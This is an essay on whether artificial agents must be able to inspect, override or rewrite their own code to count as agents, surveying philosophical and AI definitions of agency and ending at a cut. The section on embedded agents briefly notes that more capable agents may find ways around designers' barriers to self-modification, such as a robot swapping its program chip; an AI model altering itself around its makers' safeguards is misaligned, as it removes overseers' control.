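# Does an agent need to inspect or rewrite its own code? Self-modification and introspective access in artificial agents

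## What the question asks

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, in very general terms, as a being with the capacity to act. Computer scientists also use the word for programs and robots that choose actions based on what they observe. Some people doubt that most of these machines are agents. They hold that a system that cannot examine, set aside or rewrite the procedure behind its choices is only following instructions. On a milder version of this view, such a system is an agent, but a lesser one.

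Suppose a delivery robot plans its own routes across a town and learns from traffic. If Mill Street has jammed on three Friday afternoons, the robot takes the ring road on the fourth. It keeps its traffic records in ordinary memory and updates them all day. Its program is in read-only memory. The processor executes the program's instructions, but the robot cannot read them as data or alter them.

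The robot's decision procedure is the rule or process that takes it from what it has observed to what it does. Here that is roughly a routine for estimating travel times plus a search for the quickest route. Its policy is a function from histories to actions, where a history is the full sequence of actions and observations so far. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) write this function as π in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. The policy covers what the robot would do after any possible history, including histories that will never happen, while the decision procedure is how it works out what to do. Two different procedures can share a policy. For example, a gigantic table listing the turn the route search would choose after each history would send the robot down the same streets as the search itself.

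Learning therefore doesn't change the policy. The policy already assigns "ring road" to histories with three Friday jams and "Mill Street" to histories without them. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about Q-learning, a standard method for learning from reward which action is best in each situation. The program's map from situations to actions changes as it learns, but its map from whole histories to actions stays the same.

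Code is the part of a system described as its fixed instructions, and state is the part described as changing while it runs. In the robot, the read-only memory is code and the traffic records are state, though this division depends partly on how one chooses to describe the system.

### Inspecting, overriding and rewriting

An agent inspects itself when it obtains information about its own decision procedure from within. Suppose the robot's makers change only its memory wiring, so that it can read its program as data. The robot can now find the line that ranks saving time above saving battery and radio that line to the depot, but it will still follow the same line when it drives.

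An agent overrides part of its decision procedure when it stops that part from determining what it does on a particular occasion. Suppose the robot with the unreadable memory has a watchdog routine that, after ten minutes behind an obstacle, cuts out the route planner and sends the robot home. The robot can read neither routine, and the planner runs unaltered the next morning. The watchdog is also part of the program, so overriding in this sense is one part of the procedure stopping another, and the agent does not escape the procedure as a whole.

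An agent rewrites its code, or self-modifies, when its own actions lastingly change its decision procedure. Suppose we remove the robot's watchdog and give the robot memory that accepts new contents at a depot terminal. Every Sunday it drives to the terminal, plugs itself in and installs whatever patch is waiting. It cannot read the old code or the new, and it cannot suspend any part of either while on the road.

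Self-access means all of these abilities together, and the original robot has none of them. A robot could have one without the others, though in practice one ability sometimes provides another. For example, a robot that could rewrite itself mid-journey could override its planner by deleting it and restoring it afterwards.

*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch 2026) makes a similar distinction, for both minds and machines, between what a system represents of its own rules and which of them it can change from inside. An automatic update can adjust a rule that the system doesn't represent at all. A person may learn a fact about their own neurons from a measurement but be unable to change them directly. In other cases the representation helps cause the change, as when someone thinks over a strategy and revises it. Koch also separates all of these from what an engineer can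 do from outside. The depot's staff may be able to read and replace every line of the robot's program, but that doesn't enable the robot to do either. If a technician installed the patch, the robot would be modified but would not have modified itself.

### Three things "agency" can mean

An agent, in the minimal sense, acts on the world in pursuit of goals and adjusts what it does to circumstances. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) see little reason to deny that even a robotic vacuum cleaner has some claim to agency if it learns a map of the room, checks the dust and switches itself on and off accordingly.

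Self-governance is acting on motives that one has assessed and accepts. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to act on that desire. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that this sort of reflection distinguishes persons from other agents. Under his proposal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, creatures that never reflect on their motives can therefore still be agents.

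A moral agent is something whose acts can be right or wrong. A bear that steals food from campers behaves purposefully but, on the usual view, does nothing wrong. This example comes from *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025). It is disputed whether a moral agent must also be answerable for its acts, and part of that dispute concerns machines that can modify the tables that determine their actions.

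Which of these a writer has in mind often depends on the example they start from. Philosophers have tended to take human intentional action as their model, which, as Pacherie (2026) points out in *Agency*, makes it hard to say anything positive about simpler forms of agency. A writer who starts from a person weighing up a career will quickly conclude that the delivery robot falls short, while one who starts from a bacterium swimming towards food probably won't.

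### The argument

A reconstruction of the case for the claim, in numbered steps, runs as follows.

1. An agent controls its conduct and does not merely produce it.
2. A system's decision procedure, together with its inputs, fixes its conduct.
3. So a system that controls its conduct must control its decision procedure.
4. Controlling a decision procedure requires being able to inspect it and alter it.
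5. So a system without self-access lacks agency.

Step 1 reflects a real worry about the standard theory of action, which holds that something is an intentional action if the right mental states (beliefs, desires, intentions) cause it in the right way. David Velleman objected in 1992 that a person can disown any of those states, so their causing a movement does not yet amount to the person's taking part. The same worry arises for the robot, because if the planner and the traffic records produce every turn, there seems to be nothing left for the robot to do. Alfred Mele's reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, is that the human agent is simply the human being who acts, and that someone moved by a disowned desire still takes part, though defectively. By the same reasoning, the robot is the whole machine that drives and delivers, so there is no need to look for it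 among its parts.

Step 2 comes close to being true by definition, at least if one counts any dice the system rolls among its inputs.

Step 3 needs the closest scrutiny. It relies on the idea that if two things jointly settle a third, a system with no control over the first two has no control over the third. The robot did not choose the traffic and cannot change its program, so by this reasoning the turn into Mill Street is not up to it. The reasoning is attractive, and people think about their own upbringing and brain chemistry in much the same way. The answer to the whole question depends mainly on whether controlling an action requires controlling the things that settle it.

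In step 4, "alter" could mean override or rewrite, and the robot that plugs itself in on Sundays can alter its program without inspecting it. A defender would presumably answer that altering a program blindly isn't controlling it, just as turning knobs at random isn't flying a plane. That seems right, but then the argument depends more on knowledge of the procedure, and less on rewriting, than the slogan suggests.

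The word "agency" also has to mean the same thing in step 1 as in step 5. Step 1 is most convincing if it is about self-governance, but step 5 is most striking if it is about minimal agency, because then the vacuum cleaner, the delivery robot and very likely the bear would not be agents. If the meaning changes between the two steps, the argument doesn't establish a conclusion about either kind of agency.

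The weaker conclusion is that a system without self-access has *less* agency than it would have with it. This needs only a weaker version of step 3, that self-access adds something to a system's control over what it does. It also fits the view that agency has several dimensions and comes in degrees. Chai and Railton list seven capacities, including representation, goal-directedness, planning, learning and autonomy, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser extent. They count self-reflection and self-regulation in light of norms among the further capacities of more sophisticated agents. A system could lack both of these and still be an agent to a modest degree.

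*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) gives a different reason to think that a fixed program limits a system. Fixed structure caps how well the system can eventually perform, and making some of that structure modifiable can only raise the cap, since the system could always restore the old values. The paper adds that the dynamics of learning might interfere. This argument is about performance, and a better chess program isn't obviously more of an agent than a worse one. Still, it shows how a lack of self-access could limit a system without disqualifying it as an agent, just as a person who can't read is unable to do many things but is still an agent.

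Published denials of machine agency tend to mix a lack of self-access with other objections. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) denies AI systems agency partly because their intentions come from outside and their behaviour is deterministic. A robot that could rewrite every line of its program could still be deterministic and owe its first goals to its makers, so neither objection is about self-access. *Against Coercion* (2026) is closer to the question. It counts an artificial agent's change to its own architecture as free when the agent's own higher-order goals, rather than its programmers, drive the change. This test identifies which self-modifications are free, but it doesn't establish that a system incapable of self-modification is not an agent.

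The closest match is in Formosa and colleagues, who hold that current AI systems fall short of full autonomy partly because they cannot critically revise the values that training gave them. They compare such systems to agents who grew up under strongly oppressive socialisation. It's a telling comparison, and it favours the weaker conclusion. People raised under oppression may be less autonomous for it, but nobody thinks they have stopped being agents. (The same paper also denies today's systems basic agency, on the separate ground that they pursue pre-programmed objectives and adapt too little to their surroundings.)

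### Lovelace and Turing

The suspicion is older than electronic computers. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed, and warned readers against exaggerating its powers. She said the engine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" and could change its processes when a specified contingency arose, but that it could not originate anything.

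Turing (1950) gave several answers to this, which he called "Lady Lovelace's Objection". He wrote that machines often surprised him, and that people who believe they cannot do so falsely assume that anyone who grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once. Later in the paper, he added that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a machine does only what someone knew how to order it to do.

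Turing made his best-known remark about self-modification in reply to a different objection, that a machine cannot be the subject of its own thought. He said that a machine may help "in making up its own programmes", predict the effect of changes to its own structure, and modify its programs after observing the results of its own behaviour. He expected all this in the near future.

Turing also saw a puzzle in how a machine's rules could change if they are supposed to describe completely how it will react, whatever its history. He conceded that in this sense the rules are "quite time-invariant", and that the rules which learning changes are less ambitious ones that hold only for a time. The robot's policy and its traffic records differ in the same way. Self-modification alone would therefore not have answered Lovelace, because a machine that rewrites its program by following its program's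 instructions is still, in her sense, doing what someone ordered.

### Agents inside the world

The robot's read-only memory makes self-access look like something that designers grant or withhold. For a physical machine that is only partly true.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he observes only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. Nothing in the game can alter him, so he can treat himself as an unchanging atom. Emmy acts in real life as an embedded agent, meaning that she is a physical part of the world she is trying to improve, so her actions can alter her. Such an agent has no clean boundary of inputs and outputs and is smaller than its environment. It can reason about itself and improve itself. Self-improvement is possible because the agent is made of the same sort of parts as everything else,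 and those parts can be rearranged.

Most formal theory is about agents like Alexei. The paper's example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that weighs up all computable environments and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI stands outside its environment and doesn't reason about its own workings, yet theorists readily call it an agent. The word "agent" therefore has an established technical use that doesn't require self-access. This doesn't refute the argument, since an idealisation can leave out something essential.

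Real machines are in Emmy's position. Everitt and colleagues state that any agent that is part of its environment and has versatile actuators, such as arms and fingers, will in principle be able to modify itself. Its program is a physical pattern in some component, and an agent that can grip, cut, plug in or drop objects can in principle do the same to that component. In their examples, a humanoid robot changes its future policy by plugging itself into a terminal to patch its code, and a Mars rover changes its own by running into a rock and damaging its computer.

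"Read-only" describes only the delivery robot's wiring. With a gripper and a screwdriver, the robot could still swap the chip that holds its program, and with wheels alone it could crack the chip by driving off a loading dock. It leaves its program alone because it has no arm, the makers sealed the case, and its model of the town doesn't include the chip. Each of these barriers can be stronger or weaker, and Everitt and colleagues expect that the more generally intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to find a way around them.

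A system therefore needs very little to have the bare power to change its own decision procedure. Any robot that can crash has it. Nobody would say that the delivery robot becomes an agent by learning to reach the loading dock, so a defender of step 4 must mean more than causing one's program to change. The system would have to aim at the change and know something about what it was changing.

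## What counts as an agent

Step 1 of the argument is that an agent controls its conduct. Most people who have tried to define agency would agree in some sense, but they mean quite different things by control, and some require very little.

### Sensors, agendas and stances

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) defines an agent very loosely, as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on that environment through effectors. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) objected that if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, then every program is an agent. Russell and Norvig, however, described the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way to sort the world into agents and non-agents.

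Franklin and Graesser wanted to separate agents from ordinary programs. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and whose actions can affect what it senses later. A payroll program fails this test because its output doesn't normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then sits idle until someone calls it again. A spell checker run on a finished document usually fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects mistakes as the person types might pass. A thermostat also passes, which Franklin and Graesser accept as the sort of strange result that definitions give at the extremes.

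An agent's "own agenda" can consist of goals that somebody else designed into it. Franklin and Graesser also say that every agent controls its own actions, so they accept something close to step 1 and still count the thermostat as an agent. They treat learning as optional, and they don't ask what a system can know or change about its own decision procedure.

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, an observer can predict what a system will do from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as something with beliefs and desires, which he called taking the intentional stance. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the view roughly as the claim that some systems are most usefully understood as agents. Someone playing against a chess program does better to ask what it is trying to do than to trace its voltages. The intentional stance helps much less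 with a thermostat, whose behavior is easy to predict from its design. On this view, whether the chess program can read its own code matters only if it changes how well talk of beliefs and desires predicts its moves.

### Agency in simple organisms

Philosophers who start from living things tend to require more of an agent. Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, defends a kind of agency that requires no beliefs or intentions, but the behavior must be the whole organism's. A single-celled organism acts when it swims away from an obstacle, but not when it digests food. Fermín Fulda similarly argues that bacteria are too adaptive to count as mere machines, although they lack the open-ended responsiveness to reasons that thinking creatures have. For Fulda, agency is a capacity to respond to the opportunities an environment offers, and it doesn't presuppose cognition.

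*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets stricter conditions. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings as an individual, be an active source of its interactions with them, and regulate those interactions by its own norms, which it can meet or fail to meet.

They illustrate each condition with a case that fails it. Gas in a container is not an individual, because only the container holds it together. A kitten whose mother warms it is an individual, and the warmth is good for it, but the mother is the active party. A person with Parkinson's disease produces their own tremors, but the tremors aren't governed by any norm of the person's own. A bacterium that swims towards food to keep its metabolism going meets all the conditions.

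The condition about activity is hard to state, because an agent and its environment always affect each other. If S is the state of the agent and E the state of the environment, then S and E each change in a way that depends on both:

dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E)

These equations don't identify the agent. Barandiaran and colleagues add that an agent can sometimes change some of the conditions that govern the interaction. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move through the air in much the same way, but the diver's muscles caused the switch from standing on rock to falling freely. By this criterion, a gliding bird can also be acting, even though the wind supplies most of the energy.

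Ordinary robots fail these conditions. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, a robot counts as one thing partly because its parts are bolted together and partly because an observer finds it useful to treat it as one. Its standards of success come from its designers or users.

Of the accounts so far, this one comes closest to requiring that an agent act on itself, since a bacterium continually rebuilds its own membrane and internal chemical network. But this rebuilding only maintains the bacterium's existing organisation. The bacterium doesn't need to obtain information about its decision procedure or make lasting changes to it. The delivery robot would still not qualify if it could read and edit every line of its program, because someone else built and repairs its body.

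### Systems that would act differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

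Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

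and if it goes left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose that the experimenters reverse the probabilities for the cheese. Going right now succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that has found this out will go left. It needs some way of finding out, so the authors imagine many repeated trials with the change in force throughout.

The same kind of experiment can show what the mouse wants. If the experimenters make getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, a mouse that wants cheese will stop adjusting to how slippery the ice is, because its position mattered only as a way to get the cheese.

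A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaced the heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. Its designers, however, would have built it differently if they had known about the new device. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, while the thermostat alone is not. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward) the same way. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different world, but the finished policy is frozen, so the agent is the larger system that includes the training process.

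The delivery robot passes without help from its makers because it keeps learning which roads are quick, but it passes only for consequences it can learn about. If someone crossed the wires to its left and right wheels and it had no way to notice, it would keep steering the wrong way.

### Adapting without rewriting

"Policy" has a narrower meaning in this definition than in the earlier discussion of the robot. Kenton and colleagues use it to mean a rule for choosing an action based on what the system observes on that occasion. The mouse's rule changes from "go right" to "go left" over many trials. But the mapping from its whole history of trials to its next move can stay the same, as the robot's does when it learns about Friday traffic. A system whose code cannot be changed can therefore meet the definition.

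The language in this area makes it easy to miss the difference. Barandiaran and Moreno (2008), in *Adaptivity*, define adaptivity as the capacity of certain systems to modify themselves in order to adjust to changes in the environment, which sounds a lot like rewriting. But what they describe is a mechanism within an organism that regulates its other processes and switches between alternatives as conditions change. The robot modifies itself in much the same sense when it updates its traffic records. Its state changes, and its code doesn't. (Barandiaran and Moreno would still deny that the robot is truly adaptive, because they think a truly adaptive system must set its own goals.)

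A system can also rewrite itself and become less adaptive. Suppose the robot that installs patches on Sundays installs a faulty one that deletes its learning routine. It has changed its own decision procedure through its own actions, and from then on it drives into the Mill Street jam every Friday. Some writers on machine responsibility define adaptability as a change in a system's own transition rules, which is closer to rewriting, but Kenton and colleagues use a weaker notion.

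### Learning as a condition of agency

Kenton and colleagues ask whether a system would adapt, while Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, focuses more on how the system came to act as it does. Räz starts from nearly the same premises as the argument for self-access, that agency requires control and that an agent has control only if the mechanism behind its actions belongs to it. But Räz thinks a mechanism comes to belong to an agent through learning. On this view, a newborn baby isn't yet an agent and becomes one by acting on the world and noticing the effects.

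Räz tests the idea on projective simulation, a simple learning model from AI. In its basic form, the model is a network of weighted links between things it can perceive and things it can do. It plays a game in which an attacker shows an arrow and then moves left or right, and the model has to move the same way to block it. Every link starts with a weight of 1, so at first the model moves at random. Each time it blocks an attack, the weight of the link it used increases by 1. After one success with the right-hand arrow, the weights for that arrow are 2 and 1, so the model will move right with probability 2/3 the next time the arrow appears. In some versions, the weights also drift gradually back towards 1, which acts as forgetting.

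After 250 rounds, the attacker starts pointing the wrong way. One version of the learning model, which had been blocking over 90% of attacks, falls below 10% and then recovers. A model hard-wired with the original correct answers drops from a perfect score to zero and stays there, while a model that always guesses stays at about 50%. Räz considers neither the hard-wired model nor the guessing model a candidate for agency, because neither acquired its mechanism or ever could. Räz attributes a very rudimentary form of agency to the learning model once its weights reflect its own experience.

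The harder case is a hard-wired model that switches to the other answer whenever an answer goes unrewarded. It copes well when the rewarded answer changes, and its behavior depends on its history. Räz still says it isn't an agent, because its designers settled in advance how it would react in every situation. Räz says an agent's output function must itself be able to change.

This distinction is less clear than it looks. The designers of the learning model chose its learning rule, and that rule fixes the probability of every move after every possible history. It's hard to see why changing a weight by a fixed rule would change the output function but switching an answer by a fixed rule would not. Räz argues more convincingly that the designers of the switching model had to anticipate what would happen, while the learning model has to work out what is appropriate as its surroundings change.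 That seems to be a useful difference of degree. In a maze with movable walls, for instance, the number of routes that designers would have to store in advance grows exponentially, so past a certain size they have to let the model learn.

Räz concedes that the basic model does not determine its own learning rule or network, and describes an extended version that can add to its own network. If the arrows come in different colours, this version creates nodes for "red", "green", "left" and "right" and learns which of them matter. When every arrow is in a new colour, the extended version can learn to ignore colour, while the basic model can only guess.

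Adding nodes is a modest kind of self-modification, and Räz thinks it gives the model more control. This supports the weaker conclusion that a system has more agency if it can shape more of its own workings. But Räz already attributes rudimentary agency to the basic model, which cannot alter its network or its learning rule and has no representation of reasons or intentions.

### Measuring agency

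If agency comes in degrees, a way of measuring it would help, and Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Active Inference*. In their view, an agent acts on its beliefs and desires, its actions follow rationally from its model of the world, and an observer can explain those actions by tracing them to its internal states. They build their agents using active inference, a theory from neurobiology. Such an agent has probabilistic beliefs about the world and preferences about what it will observe, and it chooses actions that should bring preferred observations or reduce its uncertainty.

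An agent is explainable if an outside observer can explain its reasoning, so a requirement of explainability does not require the agent to inspect itself. Engineers could understand every step of a system's reasoning even if the system had no information about any of it.

To measure agency, Wilson and colleagues use empowerment, which is the most information that an agent's choice of action could carry about what it observes next:

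empowerment = max I(A; O)

Here A is the action, O is the next observation, I is the mutual information between them in bits, and the maximum is over all probability distributions on the actions. If an agent has n actions and no two can lead to the same observation, its empowerment is log₂ n.

Wilson and colleagues calculate empowerment for an agent in a maze with two arms, one containing cheese and the other an electric shock. The agent can enter the left arm, enter the right arm or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it enters an arm, it can't leave. At the start, the agent can't tell the arms apart, and each has a 50% chance of containing the cheese. It therefore has only two distinguishable options, entering an arm or visiting the cue, and its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If it enters an arm, every later action leads to the same observation, so its empowerment drops to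 0. If it visits the cue, it can distinguish all three options, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. The paper calls these intermediate, low and high agency.

The agent's code can be the same at all of these points while its position and its knowledge of the maze change, so the measure doesn't track self-access. It may not track agency very well either. An agent that visits the cue and then goes to eat the cheese scores high at one step and zero at the next, although it has done exactly what it set out to do. The paper also considers a version of the measure that takes account of what the agent will actually choose. A cheese-loving agent then scores zero throughout because it always makes the same choices, which is awkward for a theory that treats acting on preferences as part of agency.

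### Agency relative to a frame

Empowerment also depends on what counts as an observation. In a widely used software version of the same maze, the agent's observations include its position, so every action leads to a different observation, and empowerment is already at its maximum when the agent starts.

Abel and colleagues think this kind of dependence affects agency in general. They restate the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues as four: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that nobody can tell whether a system meets any of them without first making some choices, which they call a reference frame.

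One can draw the boundary between an agent and its surroundings in more than one place. When a person uses a stick, the stick can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. With a neural network, the boundary can go around the whole network and its random-number generator, or around only its last few layers.

Kenton and colleagues point out that whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables a causal model includes. In one of their examples, a reinforcement-learning system has a critic that predicts rewards and an actor that uses those predictions to choose actions. A detailed model of this system contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser model contains only one.

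Goals are even easier to attribute. A broken thermostat stuck at 20° could be said to have the goal of setting the room to 20°, and a rock the goal of rolling downhill. Dismissing these goals as trivial requires a further principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, such as Dennett's test of whether it is useful to explain the system in terms of goals. Adaptivity raises the same difficulty. A fixed rule that maps inputs to outputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the system must give a different output for the same input.

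Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to later work. They call the choices behind a frame arbitrary, which seems too strong, since some frames predict a system's behaviour far better than others. Barandiaran and colleagues would also object, because they required an agent to supply its own boundary and norms so that these wouldn't depend on an observer. Abel and colleagues borrow their conditions without that requirement.

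If Abel and colleagues are right that agency depends on where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn, the ability to inspect or rewrite one's own code is no firmer a test of agency, because it depends on that boundary too. A robot that installs a software patch is modifying itself if the boundary encloses the whole robot, but if it encloses only the processor, the memory that holds the program is part of the environment.

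### Four systems compared

The table applies these accounts, roughly in the order above, to a thermostat, a chess program that searches ahead but never learns, a dog, and the original delivery robot, which learns from traffic but can't read or alter its program. Only a few of the verdicts, mostly about the thermostat, appear in the original accounts. The rest come from applying the accounts' criteria to new cases.

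| What makes a system an agent | Thermostat | Fixed chess program | Dog | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It senses and acts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It pursues an agenda over time | Yes | Yes, during a game | Yes | Yes |
| Beliefs and desires usefully explain it | Barely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It acts as a whole organism | No | No | Yes | No |
| It maintains itself and has its own norms | No | No | Yes | No |
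| It would adapt if its actions had different effects | Only together with its designers | Only together with its designers | Yes | Yes, for effects it can learn about |
| It acquired its way of acting by learning | No | No | Yes | In part |
| Empowerment | At most 1 bit | About 4.3 bits at the first move | Varies | Up to 1.6 bits at a junction with three exits |
| It meets four conditions relative to a frame | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends |

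(The figure for the chess program is log₂ 20, since White has 20 legal opening moves and each leaves a different position on the board.)

None of these criteria requires a system to inspect, override or rewrite its decision procedure. Where the chess program falls short because it doesn't learn, its makers could help by letting it record past games and learn from them, without giving it access to its code.

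### Is this kind of agency too thin?

A defender of the argument can reply that these accounts count too many things as agents. If even a thermostat might be an agent, then agents don't need self-access, but the word "agent" no longer picks out anything people care about. Some proponents of these accounts partly agree. Räz explicitly uses a "thinner" notion of agency than the one in debates about human action, and Franklin and Graesser expect their class of agents to be too large to be useful until someone adds further requirements.

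The defender can also point to richer accounts of agency. Richard Ngo's 2020 list of what makes a system goal-directed includes self-awareness, along with planning and flexibility. Kenton and colleagues cite the list as describing a much stronger kind of agency than theirs. Self-awareness is at least related to inspecting oneself, though a system could have a self-model, and know that it is a robot with a low battery, without being able to read its program. Harry Frankfurt's distinction between persons and "wantons", who never reflect on their motives, is another natural source for the defender.

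This is a reasonable reply, but step 5 must then be about the richer kind of agency too, which leaves open whether the delivery robot is an agent in the way that a dog is. An account of agency can also be demanding without requiring self-access. Barandiaran and colleagues exclude thermostats, chess programs and ordinary robots because these systems don't maintain themselves or have norms of their own. The defender therefore needs a reason to think that the richer kind of agency requires self-access in particular, and must say how much is enough, since a person who picks a career after months of reflection can't examine or rewrite most of what went on in their brain while deciding.

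## What counts as rewriting one's own program

According to step 4 of the argument, controlling a decision procedure requires being able to inspect and alter it. The requirement to alter it depends on there being a fact about whether a system alters its procedure or merely runs it. But that distinction depends on how one describes the machine, even though it looked easy to draw for the delivery robot, which keeps its program in read-only memory and its traffic records in writable memory. Every machine that rewrites its program can also be described as one whose program never changes.

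### Two lawnmowers

A robot lawnmower works in strips. It can tell only whether there is grass or fence ahead, and it starts with two rules:

1. If there is grass ahead, drive forward.
2. If there is fence ahead, make a U-turn to the left.

With these rules alone, it would go back over the strip it had just mown, because it needs to turn left at one end of the lawn and right at the other.

One manufacturer solves this by keeping the rules in rewritable memory and adding an instruction to rule 2: after turning, change "left" in this rule to "right", or "right" to "left". This mower edits its own program every time it reaches the fence.

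A rival manufacturer keeps its mower's rules in read-only memory, so the mower never edits its program. The manufacturer also adds a flag, a single bit of ordinary memory that starts at 0. Under rule 2, the mower turns left if the flag is 0 and right if it is 1, then flips the flag.

| Ahead | Rewriting mower: rule 2 reads | Flag mower: flag | What both mowers do | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
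| Grass | "left" | 0 | Drive forward | No change |
| Fence | "left" | 0 | U-turn left | Rule reads "right"; flag is 1 |
| Grass | "right" | 1 | Drive forward | No change |
| Fence | "right" | 1 | U-turn right | Rule reads "left"; flag is 0 |

The mowers start in step, with "left" in one and 0 in the other, and every row of the table keeps them in step. They therefore do the same thing after every possible sequence of observations, which means they have the same policy.

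### The general construction

The same thing can be done with any self-modifying machine. At each moment the machine has a program p and some other memory s. It makes an observation o, takes an action a, and ends up with a new program p′ and new memory s′:

(p′, s′, a) = F(p, s, o)

F is whatever carries out the program, such as the circuits of a processor or an interpreter (a program that runs other programs). In the rewriting mower, p is the text of the two rules, s is empty, and F is the mechanism that finds the rule for the current observation and obeys it. Now treat the program and the memory as a single thing, m = (p, s):

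(m′, a) = F(m, o)

This equation describes a machine with a fixed program, F, and a changing memory, m. The machine is the same as before, but what used to be its program is now data that F reads.

A change of memory can also be described as a change of program. Suppose the delivery robot has recorded that Mill Street takes 12 minutes. A programmer could have written that time into the program itself, so we can describe each update to the records as the robot replacing its program with a slightly different one. More generally, if a fixed program G uses a memory s, each value of s gives a program "G with s written in", and every change to s is a switch from one of these programs to another.

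Programmers routinely describe the same Python script both as a program and as a text file that the interpreter reads. Whether a machine can rewrite its program therefore depends on which part of the machine we call the program.

### Choosing the next policy

Everitt and colleagues do say which part. In their model of self-modification, every action has two components, something the agent does to the world and the name of the policy it will follow next:

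aₜ = (wₜ, pₜ₊₁)

A lookup rule turns each name into a policy. If the names are computer programs, the lookup rule is an interpreter. If there is only one name, the agent has to keep the policy it started with, and the model reduces to an ordinary agent.

Q-learning doesn't count as self-modification in this model because it keeps to one policy as it learns. But the agents that do count also appear to follow a single policy if we look only at their effects on the world. An agent's initial policy picks its first action and the policy it will use second. That second policy, given the first observation, picks the second action and the third policy, and so on. The initial policy and the lookup rule therefore determine what the agent does to the world after every possible sequence of observations.

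Everitt and colleagues keep the names separate because they want to know which changes an agent would choose to make, and that choice depends on how the agent values its future. The distinction is useful for that purpose, but one could not find it by watching the agent's outward behaviour.

In their model, even an agent with complete freedom to rewrite itself could not adopt every policy. They deliberately overestimate the agent's abilities by letting it switch to any named policy at any time, but some policies must go without names. If programs serve as names, there are only as many names as whole numbers, and there are more possible maps from histories to actions than that. Other naming schemes have the same problem, because a policy can respond to each history by choosing any of the names, so there are always more policies than names.

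### Ashby's argument

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, an early contributor to cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), reached a similar conclusion by a different route. In *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (1947), Ashby noted that many people denied a machine could be fully determinate and still spontaneously change its internal organisation. He thought the question mattered for the brain, which seemed to have both properties. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019) reports that Ashby introduced the term "self-organizing system" to show that a strictly deterministic machine could also change its own organisation.

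The 1947 paper relied on variables that stay constant for a while and then jump. The rest of the machine follows one rule until such a variable jumps, and a different rule afterwards. The flag in the second mower behaves like this. Someone who watched the wheels without knowing about the flag would think that the mower had reorganised itself at the fence.

Ashby (1962), in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, argued that strictly speaking no machine reorganises itself. The online notebook entry *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* gives the steps. Ashby defined a system's organisation as the rule that takes its present state to its future state. A self-organising system would have to change this rule. If the rule depends on the system's current state, the rule and that dependence together form another rule, which doesn't change. If the rule depends on an outside input, it can change, but the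 input is responsible. Counting the source of the input as part of the system gives a larger system whose rule depends only on its own state, and that rule doesn't change either.

This restates the construction with F. It doesn't really contradict the 1947 paper, which used the same notion of organisation and showed how the rule could *appear* to change. Berrisford (2017), in *More on self-organisation varieties*, quotes Ashby's explanation of this appearance: a machine S seems to organise itself when it is coupled to another machine, and S can then be self-organising within the larger whole. Ashby's homeostat was built this way. Jeffrey Goldstein, who introduced a reprint of Ashby's 1962 paper, explains that the homeostat's upper level made random changes that could reorganise its lower level, and that the homeostat had no innate tendency to change itself.

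The argument isn't specific to machines. If a brain obeys fixed physical laws, an unchanging rule takes its present states to future ones, so it never reorganises itself in Ashby's strict sense. This holds even if the laws involve chance, because a rule that assigns probabilities to future states can also be constant. So if step 4 requires strict self-reorganisation, its defenders must accept that people aren't agents either.

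They could reasonably ask for the looser kind, in which one part of a system changes another. Berrisford compares this to two tennis players who stop a match, agree on a new rule and start again. The players, rather than the match itself, change the rules and then play by them. The delivery robot already does something like this, since its learning routine changes the numbers that its route planner uses.

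### Self-modification with nothing exempt

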